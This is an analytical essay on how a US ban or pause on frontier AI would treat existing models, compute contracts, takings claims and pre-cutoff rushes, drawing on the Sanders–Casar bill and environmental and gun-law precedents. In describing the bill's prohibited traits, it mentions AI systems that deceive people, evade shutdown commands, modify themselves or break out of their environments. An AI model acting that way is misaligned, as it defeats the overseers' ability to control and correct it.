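# Grandfathering, Compensation and Takings Claims When a Country Bans Frontier AI Development

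## What would a national halt stop, and whose money is at stake?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In 2026 they include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A halt measure is a national law or order that stops their development, either temporarily (a pause) or permanently (a ban). Its advocates fear that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. But the companies that build these models have been doing so lawfully, and they and their backers have promised hundreds of billions of dollars to continue. A halt would therefore raise an old legal question: when a state forbids a business it used to allow, what happens to the assets bought for that business, and who bears the loss?

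Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule, usually by setting a cut-off date. Withdrawal means ordering an existing model out of use, or having it disabled or destroyed. The police power is a government's general authority to restrict conduct to protect health, safety and order. Compensation is money the state pays owners for losses caused by its order, either because the law requires it or because the legislature chooses to. In the United States, the constitutional duty to pay depends on whether the order counts as a "taking" of private property. No court has ruled on a halt to frontier AI, so any prediction of how a claim would end is an inference from other kinds of cases.

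### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A model starts out as a very large set of numbers, most of them random. The developer's software runs text through it, makes it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of these predictions, the model becomes useful. The numbers, called weights, are for practical purposes the model itself, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of material so that it follows instructions or writes working code. Training and running models both require compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity.

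Developers make their money from deployment. They keep the model's weights private on servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Many customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that the model reads or writes, while individuals can pay a monthly subscription, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. (Some developers publish their weights instead, and a government would struggle to recall those copies.) Answering requests also takes compute, often on the same kinds of chips as training, so the chips could still be used if a government banned only training. If it also withdrew the models on sale, the chips' owner would have to find another use or buyer for them.

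Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until someone has trained it, so legislators who want to act before then tend to set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The usual threshold in the American debate is 10^25 operations, or ten trillion trillion. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a leading AI chip of 2023, would take about 317 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would take twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. That is a modest undertaking for the companies discussed below, though it would be a large one for a university.

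### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The main US proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, as the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

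The ban applies to systems based on what they can do. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives two alternative definitions of artificial superintelligence: a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier outline by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance or could easily be modified to match it. Whether the law says "match" or "exceed" could determine whether an owner's model is a lawful product. The bill also bans systems with what its drafters call precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological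 weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Depending on how regulators interpret these characteristics, the ban might cover some models already on sale.

The pause would cover AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. According to The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, or deploying one not already released. Specialised tools and smaller models outside the bill's prohibitions would stay lawful. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical breakthroughs.

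The pause would begin immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, so a president or Congress unwilling to staff the department could prolong the pause indefinitely. Developers would still have less freedom after the pause than they have now, because they would need a charter from the department and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

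People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes loss of the authorisation to operate, forfeiture of intellectual property and assets connected with a violation, and a power to have dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Forfeiture is a punishment for breaking the law, but the compensation question is mostly about companies that obey it and lose a great deal of money by stopping work on the day it takes effect.

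The bill will not become law in its present form. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, found that the Senate version had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. The House version went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not passed both chambers lapses with it. The sponsors would have to introduce a new bill, possibly with different text, so details such as the 10^25 threshold are provisional. Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January, when his allies will be stronger because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms.

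Controlling the agenda is still far from enacting a statute. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* gave the bill long odds, noting that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI. The odds have improved since September, but probably not enough for enactment in 2027.

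### The assets and their owners

Some of the property at stake would keep most of its value under a halt on new models, and would lose it only if the government also withdrew existing ones.

| Asset | Who has money in it | Halt on new models only | Withdrawal of existing models as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of models on sale | The developer | Stay in use, but age | No lawful commercial use |
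| Weights of finished but unreleased models | The developer | No lawful sale while the halt lasts | The same, perhaps with destruction |
| Income from deployed models | The developer, cloud companies that resell access, businesses that build products on the models | Continues without upgrades | Stops |
| Chips and data centres | Cloud companies, developers, their lenders | Can run existing models and narrower AI | Narrower AI, other computing or resale |
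| Long-term compute contracts | The developer owes the payments and the supplier counts on them | The developer may owe money for capacity it cannot fill | The same, with much less income to pay from |
| Shares and loans | Founders, staff, funds, other technology companies, lenders | Fall with expected growth | Fall further, and lenders may lose too |

The best public figures for a single developer come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, though the company still made an operating loss of $693 million in that period. Its headline loss was $80.7 billion,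 but this is a poor guide to the business because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation. US rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited ones for part of a year, so the 2026 figures deserve more caution than the earlier ones.

Figures for the third quarter are even less certain, and none comes from audited accounts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue for Anthropic. OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in share awards to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

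Anthropic has committed to spend far more on compute than it spends now. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. Estimates of its future commitments vary with what they include. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attaches a "$441 billion asterisk" to the company's results. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds up the contracts with named suppliers, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, to roughly $637 billion. The New York Times counted up to $807 billion over the coming decade, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, but that total includes conditional agreements and others whose cost depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver.

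Spread evenly over ten years, the highest figure comes to about $81 billion a year, about four and a half times Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026. Commitments on that scale make sense only for a company that expects to grow very fast, and a halt would undercut that expectation. Suppliers do much of the capital spending themselves, because they must buy the chips and construct the buildings before the developer pays to use them. The split of losses between the developer and its suppliers would depend on cancellation terms, which vary by contract.

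Valuations are the largest sums at stake and the least reliable. Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, and press reports in October expected a stock-market value of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that some investors had settled near the bottom of that range by early November, and that OpenAI accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion after first seeking $1.5 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was still trying to complete that round on 2 December. Such valuations take the price of a small share of a company and apply it to the whole. No auditor has checked them, and the owners could not all sell at that price.

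OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation also mostly reflects expectations about its future. It was about 31 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* likewise says that these valuations depend on continued technological breakthroughs, which a halt would forbid. Investors have actually paid in much less. thezvi counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic over its life, of which $131 billion was still on hand. Compensating investors for what they put into a company would therefore cost a fraction of compensating them for its market value.

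Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and compete with it, so one order would affect them in several ways. Any estimate of total losses has to avoid double counting. If a developer loses $100 billion in value, its shareholders lose that same $100 billion, and a government that compensated both would pay twice for one loss, but a supplier whose contract collapses has suffered a separate loss.

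### A developer worth $500 billion

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. Investors attribute $300 billion of that to frontier models it has yet to build and $120 billion to models already on sale. The remaining $80 billion is the resale value of its chips and data centres.

A halt on only new models eliminates the $300 billion, which is 60% of the company's value. If the government also withdraws the existing models, the loss rises to $420 billion, or 84%, and the owners are left with $80 billion in hardware. Grandfathering the existing models is therefore worth $120 billion to this developer, or 24% of the company's value.

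The split is an assumption. Investors do not publish how much of a share price they assign to the next model and how much to growing sales of the current one, and a developer with a strong existing product would lose less than 60%. The case also holds the other values steady, but a real halt would change them. Models on sale might gain value once no rival could release a better one, or lose it as they aged without updates. The hardware might not fetch $80 billion if every developer in the country were selling at once. If this developer had also promised $80 billion for data-centre capacity that it could neither use nor cancel, withdrawal would leave its shareholders with nothing.

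## What would happen to models already in use and compute already bought?

A legislature has several options between leaving an existing model alone and erasing it. They differ in how much income the owner keeps and how much danger remains.

| Option | What the owner keeps | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | The model, its income and the right to improve it | All of it, and more if further training makes the model more capable |
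| Exemption with a freeze on changes | Income from a product that ages | Whatever the model can already do, including flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Time-limited exemption | Income until a fixed date, and time to move customers elsewhere | All of it until that date |
| Removal of named capabilities | Most of the income, if few customers need those capabilities | Capabilities that testers missed or that someone restores |
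| Withdrawal from sale | The weights, but no income from them | Theft or secret use of the stored weights |
| Destruction of the weights | Chips, data and expertise | Hidden copies, and retraining by people who know how |

A full exemption is hard to enforce, because a developer could keep training an exempt model until it was effectively a new model. Freezing exempt models would prevent this, but a developer could still make an unchanged model more capable by giving it better tools, letting it compute for longer before it answers, or running many copies together. A strict freeze would also stop developers from using fine-tuning to correct dangerous behaviour that users discover after release. A regulator could permit changes that reduce danger, but it would then have to test each one. Any exemption also gives firms a reason to rush models out before the cut-off date.

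The share of a model's future income that a time-limited exemption protects depends on how quickly that income declines. If it halves every year, the first two years bring in 75% of the total, so an owner with a two-year exemption loses only a quarter. But a halt on new models would slow the decline, since no rival could release a better one. If income fell by only 20% a year, the first two years would bring in 36% of the total. A two-year exemption could therefore protect a much smaller share of income under a halt than today's market suggests.

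Removing named capabilities would be the best compromise if it worked reliably. Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it "unlearn" the underlying knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had apparently unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the others, so much of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights. This matters less for a model on a guarded server than for one that outsiders can retrain, but a thief who copied the weights could retrain the model in the same way.

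Withdrawing a model has the advantage of being reversible. An owner that keeps the weights in storage still has something to sell if the law changes. Destroying the weights removes that possibility and may not end the danger, because it is very hard to prove that no other copy exists, and a developer that kept its data and code could train a similar model again if it had the compute.

### Published weights

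None of these options works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for download in 2024 and reported that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The model's 405 billion numbers take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Slightly compressed, the model runs on a single server with eight data-centre chips.

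A government could order Meta and the big download sites to remove the model's weights and forbid companies to sell access to the model, which would stop most ordinary commercial use. But it could not find copies on private drives or reach those in other countries, and the people most willing to misuse the model are the least likely to delete it. Meta would lose little direct income because it gave the weights away, but businesses that had built products on the model could no longer use it.

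A government could withdraw a model almost completely if it ran only on its developer's servers, but much of the use of a published model would continue. Governments therefore have good reason to act before a model is published. The difficulty of recalling published models does not justify exempting hosted ones, because the most capable hosted models are stronger than any available for download.

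### Existing models under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill's temporary pause and its permanent ban seem to treat models already on sale differently. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would bar the deployment only of unreleased systems, so a model on sale when the law took effect could apparently stay on sale. Because changes would be forbidden, the pause would in effect exempt existing models but freeze them. The freeze would be strict, since it would also stop business customers from fine-tuning a covered model for their own work. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that Casar has assured the public that nobody is coming to take away their ChatGPT.

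That assurance is harder to reconcile with the permanent ban, which would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, own or fund superintelligence or any system with precursor characteristics, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. These characteristics include helping with weapons design, evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself. Press accounts mention no exemption for models already on sale, so a model with these characteristics could still be illegal even if the pause allowed it.

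Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill forbids. The objection has force because the abilities the sponsors describe are close to the characteristics the bill prohibits. In their press release, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they write that AI models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create viruses never seen before and automate research into smarter AI.

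Whether the objection succeeds depends on how regulators would test a model. A chatbot on sale may refuse to help design a pathogen even though its weights contain the relevant knowledge. Many current models might pass if the regulator tested them with safeguards on, but fewer would pass if it tested the weights without safeguards, which is the more sensible test for a model that someone might steal. Even an encyclopedia provides some help with weapons design, so the regulator would also have to decide how much help is too much.

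The definition of superintelligence is a smaller threat to current models, but not a negligible one. On 3 September, the day the sponsors published their earlier outline, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Artificial general intelligence is a loose term for AI that equals people at most intellectual work. If Brockman was right, the outline's "match" wording would have banned Astra. The bill's "exceed" wording gives a model like Astra more room, though its successor may not have the same room.

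If the ban includes the word "own", a developer could not keep a prohibited model's weights even on a disconnected disk, and withdrawing the model would mean destroying it. Tom's Guide lists acquiring and distributing among the forbidden acts, but not owning. Under that narrower list, a developer might be able to archive a model it had built lawfully. The outline by Sanders and Casar points to a graduated approach, in which the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and require destruction only for superintelligence. Removing a capability means modifying the model, so the final text would need to exempt supervised changes from the freeze.

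Neither the outline nor the press release mentions compensation, but owners can sue under the Fifth Amendment whether or not a statute provides for payment. Developers would also need a wind-down period to comply. Without one, a company holding a newly prohibited model would be in breach, and exposed to forfeiture, from the first day.

### Three other drafts

Other proposals mostly leave existing models in use and focus on preventing stronger ones. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. The agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits training. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the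 threshold in the Sanders bill, and cap further training of a finished model at 10^23. It aims to preserve access to current AI applications that are safe.

The MIRI draft is stricter about hardware. Governments would move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, into facilities that inspectors could monitor. Monitoring is needed because existing models would stay in use, and somebody has to check that the chips lawfully running them are not also training new ones. Owners would keep their chips and the income from them, but they would lose control over where the chips are kept and some secrecy about their use.

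ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, puts more weight on what systems can do. *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Alongside a licensing system, it would prohibit AI that improves other AI and AI that can break out of its environment. This prohibition would protect the public from an old model that turns out to be dangerous. But as with the precursor characteristics in the Sanders bill, an owner could not tell from a model's release date whether the law prohibits it.

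The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI rather than halting its development, has a transition rule for existing models. Article 111 gives companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties, which include technical documentation and a summary of the training data. The rule is more lenient for older "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the Act generally applies to them only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. A developer can therefore leave such a system alone or update it under the new rules, whereas the Sanders pause would forbid the update.

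Article 111 gives no such protection from the Act's outright prohibitions, which cover practices such as manipulative AI that causes significant harm. This distinction is sensible and would also apply to a halt. Owners need time to prepare documents for an old product, but if a legislature believes that a product could kill large numbers of people, its age is no reason to leave it on sale. The distinction would help an American developer only if its model were regulated rather than prohibited.

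### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a commercial frontier model, went offline for a time after U.S. government intervention. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, later complained that the Commerce Department had awkwardly fallen back on an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public because of their hacking abilities, according to the Hungarian outlet Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

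Export law is an odd tool for this purpose because it governs who may receive a product, particularly abroad, not whether the product may exist. When customers reach a model over the internet, a developer that must exclude foreign users but cannot reliably identify them may see no safe option except to block everyone. A court hearing a claim for the losses would then have to decide whether the government's restriction or the company's choice to shut down completely caused them.

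Lieu supports a bill that would deal with such emergencies. As Mandiner describes it, companies would report AI incidents to the government and prepare a formal response, ranging from a slowdown to a complete stop. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told the BBC a month earlier that the company wanted more government involvement and the ability to slow down.

The case shows how exposed customers of hosted models are. They have no copy of the weights, so when the developer closes access, any product built on the model stops working until they adapt it to another one. In June they could switch to older Claude models or to Anthropic's rivals. A national withdrawal would remove many of those substitutes at once, and for much longer, so customers would probably lose more than they did in the suspension.

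### Contracts for compute

A halt would not automatically release anyone from a contract for chips or data-centre capacity. Courts excuse a party when a new law forbids what it promised to do, a doctrine called supervening illegality. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railway had settled an injury claim by promising a couple free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, and the Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. A contract to train a frontier model for a client would probably also become unenforceable under a halt.

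Compute contracts are harder to escape. Supplying chips and paying for them would both remain lawful, so a developer would have to argue that the halt had destroyed the contract's purpose. American courts accept that argument only when very little of the purpose is left. Two California cases from 1944 show how courts apply this test. In *Lloyd v. Murphy*, a tenant had leased premises mainly to sell new cars, and wartime rules then restricted those sales. The landlords offered to lower the rent and allow other uses, and the court held the tenant to the lease. In *20th Century Lites v. Goodman*, a business had rented neon signs, and a wartime order then banned lighting them at night. The court released the business from the contract.

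Training chips look much more like the car showroom, since they can also run finished models or do other computing. The comparison is imperfect because training ties thousands of chips together with expensive networking that most other work does not need, and developers can put training sites far from customers, where electricity is cheap. But a court would probably count these other uses even if they were less profitable.

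The wording of the contract can change this result. A force majeure clause excuses the parties from performing after listed events outside their control, which may include acts of government. New York's highest court held in *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987) that such a clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically covers the event. Many commercial contracts exclude payment obligations from the clause, so a supplier might be free to stop delivering while its customer still had to pay.

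Take-or-pay clauses pose the greatest financial risk to developers. Under these clauses, a buyer must pay for a minimum quantity even if it takes less, because the supplier has borrowed to build capacity for that buyer. Suppose a developer has reserved $10 billion of computing a year and must pay for at least 80% of it. After a halt on new models, it needs only $5 billion to serve existing customers but still owes $8 billion. If the contract allows resale and the spare $3 billion of capacity sells for half price, the developer loses $1.5 billion a year. If the government withdraws the existing models too, the developer has to resell the full $8 billion. At half price, it loses $4 billion a year and has no income from models to cover the loss.

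New regulation has occasionally freed a buyer from a minimum-purchase commitment. In *International Minerals & Chemical Corp. v. Llano* (1985), a company had agreed to buy a minimum amount of natural gas for its potash plant in New Mexico. State pollution rules then led it to switch to a process that needed much less gas. A federal appeals court excused it from paying for the gas it had not taken, relying on a contract clause that adjusted the minimum when the buyer was unable to receive gas for reasons beyond its control. Developers whose contracts include a similar adjustment clause would have a respectable argument, but others would probably have to negotiate.

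Half-built data centres are a separate problem. In March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill, Sanders introduced S. 4214, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would bar companies from starting or continuing to build or upgrade large AI data centres until Congress passed safety, labour and environmental laws, according to congress.wiki's *artificial intelligence data center moratorium act*. A company that had already poured the foundations would have to stop, with loans outstanding and nothing yet to rent out.

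An English case suggests how courts might treat the building contracts. In *Metropolitan Water Board v. Dick, Kerr* (1918), a wartime order stopped work on a reservoir. The contract allowed extra time for delays, but the House of Lords held that such a long and uncertain interruption had ended the contract. American courts need not follow that decision, and a short moratorium might only postpone the work. But a moratorium that lasts until Congress passes several contested laws has no predictable end, which strengthens the case for treating the contract as over. The builder could then walk away, leaving the owner with an unfinished site. Takings law would determine whether the government owes anything for a contract that its order ended.

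## How do firms behave when a ban exempts what existed before a set date?

Firms that expect a rule to exempt existing assets have a reason to build more of them before the cut-off date. After that date, newcomers face a stricter rule or cannot build at all, so exempt assets are worth more and their owners have a reason to keep them running longer. Economists have measured both responses in other industries.

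### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The longest-running American example of such an exemption covers power plants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to strict emission standards for new plants but exempted most old ones. The drafters seem to have expected old plants to wear out and cleaner ones to replace them, but the old plants lasted. Potts (2019) reported that more than 60% of power plants were still wholly exempt from many of the Act's requirements, and that only about a quarter had fully updated their pollution controls.

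In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) uses a simple model to explain why strict standards for new plants delay the closure of old ones. An owner runs a plant until the rising cost of maintaining it equals the revenue it brings in. Suppose an old plant earns $50 million a year, and maintenance costs $30 million now and $2 million more each year. The owner closes it after ten years. If strict standards make new plants more expensive, companies build fewer of them and the price of electricity rises. If the higher price raises the old plant's revenue to $56 million a year, it stays open for 13 years.

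Such delays can increase pollution if new equipment is cleaner than old. Stavins describes a study of American cars by the economist Howard Gruenspecht, who estimated that tighter standards for new cars from 1981 cut their sales by 2% to 5% over five years. Drivers kept older, dirtier cars on the road. Compared with what they would have been without the tighter standards, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher for four years, but 4.5% lower by 1990. The harm was temporary because most old cars are scrapped within a decade or two, but power plants can run much longer.

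There is strong evidence that regulation delayed the replacement of old power plant equipment, but the evidence on whether this increased pollution is mixed. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993), in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, studied 44 privately owned electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that regulation made the utilities' equipment 3.29 years older on average, an increase of 24.6%, but found no statistically significant effect of that ageing on sulphur dioxide emissions. Stavins suggests this is because new coal plants had stopped becoming more fuel-efficient in the 1970s, so an old plant may not have polluted much more than a new one. An earlier study by Maloney and Brady, which he cites, found that the delay had harmed the environment.

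Exemptions also survive for political reasons. Stavins argues that established firms like strict standards for new plants because the standards keep out competitors, and that legislators like them because the cost falls on plants not yet built. An exemption for existing frontier models would similarly appeal to companies that already have such models, but it would not help a start-up without one.

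### Where does maintenance end?

The power-plant exemption has always had a limit. Under New Source Review, the permit programme for new and substantially altered plants, an old plant must meet modern standards if its owner makes a major modification that increases emissions. Routine maintenance does not count as a major modification. The libertarian Cato Institute's *New Source Review* objects that Congress never defined a substantial modification, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly settled the question in informal negotiations with owners.

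The vague allowance for minor repairs was easy to abuse, since an owner who replaces a boiler piece by piece can end up with an almost new one. Flatt and Connolly, in *‘Grandfathered’ Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control*, say that some companies deliberately used the allowance to evade the law. In 1999 the government began suing utilities that it accused of disguising major upgrades as maintenance.

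One of those suits reached the Supreme Court as *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Duke had renovated old coal units so that they could run for more hours a year. It argued that the work was not a modification because the units emitted no more in any given hour. The Court held that the EPA could count annual emissions instead, so a repair that lets a unit run longer can count as a modification. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* treats the case as a sign of how far the courts have had to manage clean-air policy.

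In 2003, the George W. Bush administration tried to draw a clear line with a rule that treated replacing equipment with a functional equivalent as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the value of the whole unit. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, concede that the lenient policy would encourage some useful modernisation, but they argue that it would discourage other modernisation that would otherwise have happened, because an owner who can keep patching an exempt plant has little reason to replace it.

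Strict enforcement can also discourage owners from maintaining exempt facilities. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that coal plants at greater risk of losing their exemption through enforcement received less investment. Their earlier working paper, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2006), found no discernible effect on fuel efficiency, so the neglect may not have done much damage. A regulator of exempt AI models would face the same choice between letting owners improve the models indefinitely and deterring owners from fixing them.

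### Upgrading an exempt model

Fine-tuning, better tools and more computing time can all make a finished model more capable. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computation would produce the same gains. Most of the techniques they surveyed matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one. On some tasks, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, might therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25.

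It is unclear whether connecting an unchanged model to a new tool, such as a web browser, would violate the bill's ban on modifying covered systems. *Duke Energy* suggests a better test. A regulator could measure what the whole system can do, including its tools and computing time, and treat a large enough increase as a modification no matter what the developer changed. This test would require regular measurements, and testers can miss abilities, but it would still be harder to evade than a rule based on changes to the model's weights.

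Data centres raise the same question about repairs. S. 4214, the Senate bill for a data-centre moratorium, would forbid "construction or upgrading" without defining an upgrade, and its definition of a data centre includes the server racks. When a chip fails, the owner will often replace it with a faster one because manufacturers discontinue old chips. After a few years, a site could have far more computing power than it had on the cut-off date. A cap on each site's total computing power would let owners make repairs without allowing that growth.

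Unlike old power plants, which tend to be dirtier than new ones, old models are usually less capable and therefore less dangerous. The exemption in the Clean Air Act hindered the Act's aim of bringing in new, cleaner plants. A halt is meant to prevent new models, so if customers keep using old ones for longer, the policy is working. The exception is a model with weak safeguards that its developer would otherwise have replaced with a safer version.

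A power plant also has a maximum output, whereas a developer can run as many copies of an exempt model as its chips allow. An exemption for one model could therefore cover a business that grows to ten times its original size. If the danger comes from the scale of use, as it might with automated hacking, the law would have to limit the compute used to run the model as well as changes to it.

Stavins also argues that exemptions do most harm when assets wear out and become obsolete slowly, as power plants and buildings do. Frontier models now become obsolete quickly, but a halt would slow this. A legislature that expected exempt models to disappear within two years, as models do now, could repeat the mistake of 1970.

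### Rushes before the date

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) is the most careful study of a rush to act before a restriction applies. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners may not destroy habitat that a protected species occupies, but they can clear similar land that it has not yet reached. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and protecting one colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales. The study used data on 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990 to test whether owners cut their trees before the birds arrived.

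Owners with more of the birds' colonies nearby did cut earlier, though the effect was modest. After allowing for timber value, land quality and tree type, the predicted chance that an owner would cut a 50-year-old stand rose from 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles to 50.9% with 171. Results were similar within ten miles but statistically insignificant within five. The economists estimate that early cutting removed enough habitat for 25 to 76 colonies. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners close to the birds were more likely to cut, and to clear the whole stand when they did.

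The rush later faded, and a follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s. The government had softened the rules by then. In 1992 it drafted guidance that roughly halved the land owners had to protect for each colony, and from 1995 it promised no further restrictions to owners who looked after their existing birds. The timing fits the theory that owners rush less when they have less to lose, but it does not prove that the softer rules ended the rush.

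Rushes can also be much larger. When North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. Owners could act before the rules changed because they could drain a field by digging a ditch with an excavator.

Gun makers have responded to cut-off dates in the same way. The federal assault-weapons ban of September 1994 exempted guns that people already lawfully owned. *Impact of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) found that speculation drove up prices before the ban and that manufacturers increased production. Roth and Koper's fuller 1997 evaluation reported that production of the main banned makes in 1994 was more than twice the average of the previous five years. Prices fell after the law took effect, which suggests that manufacturers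 had made too many. Buyers could also still get slightly altered versions of the banned guns.

Machine guns had no such lawful substitute. On 10 April 1986 the House of Representatives added a ban to a wider gun bill, and President Reagan signed it on 19 May. Private citizens could keep and trade only machine guns that were lawfully in private hands by that day. Makers had less than six weeks, which they used to register receivers, the part that legally counts as the gun, so that they could build them into complete weapons later. The evidence for this rush comes mostly from people in the trade, and no study of it is as careful as the one on woodpeckers. But the result is clear in prices, with common models that once sold for hundreds of dollars now selling for tens of thousands.

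A partly trained model could serve the same purpose as the receiver. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training and can resume from any of them. If a law exempted every model that "existed" on the cut-off date, a developer could start several large runs before then, save the results and claim the right to finish them. To prevent this, the statute would need to limit the exemption to completed models and treat any further training as new.

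### How much training fits into six months?

The size of the rush before an AI halt would depend on how much training firms could do before the cutoff date. Over six months, 10,000 of the leading AI chips of 2023, running at 40% of full speed, could perform 6.3 × 10^25 operations, about six times the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A cluster of 100,000 chips, like the one Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024, could perform 6.3 × 10^26, about 63 times the threshold and nearly 17 times the computation Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

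Shorter notice would be of limited help, because any notice period long enough for an orderly wind-down is also long enough to train another covered model. The 100,000-chip cluster would pass the threshold in three days and could reach ten times the threshold in 30 days. Chips released since 2023 are even faster.

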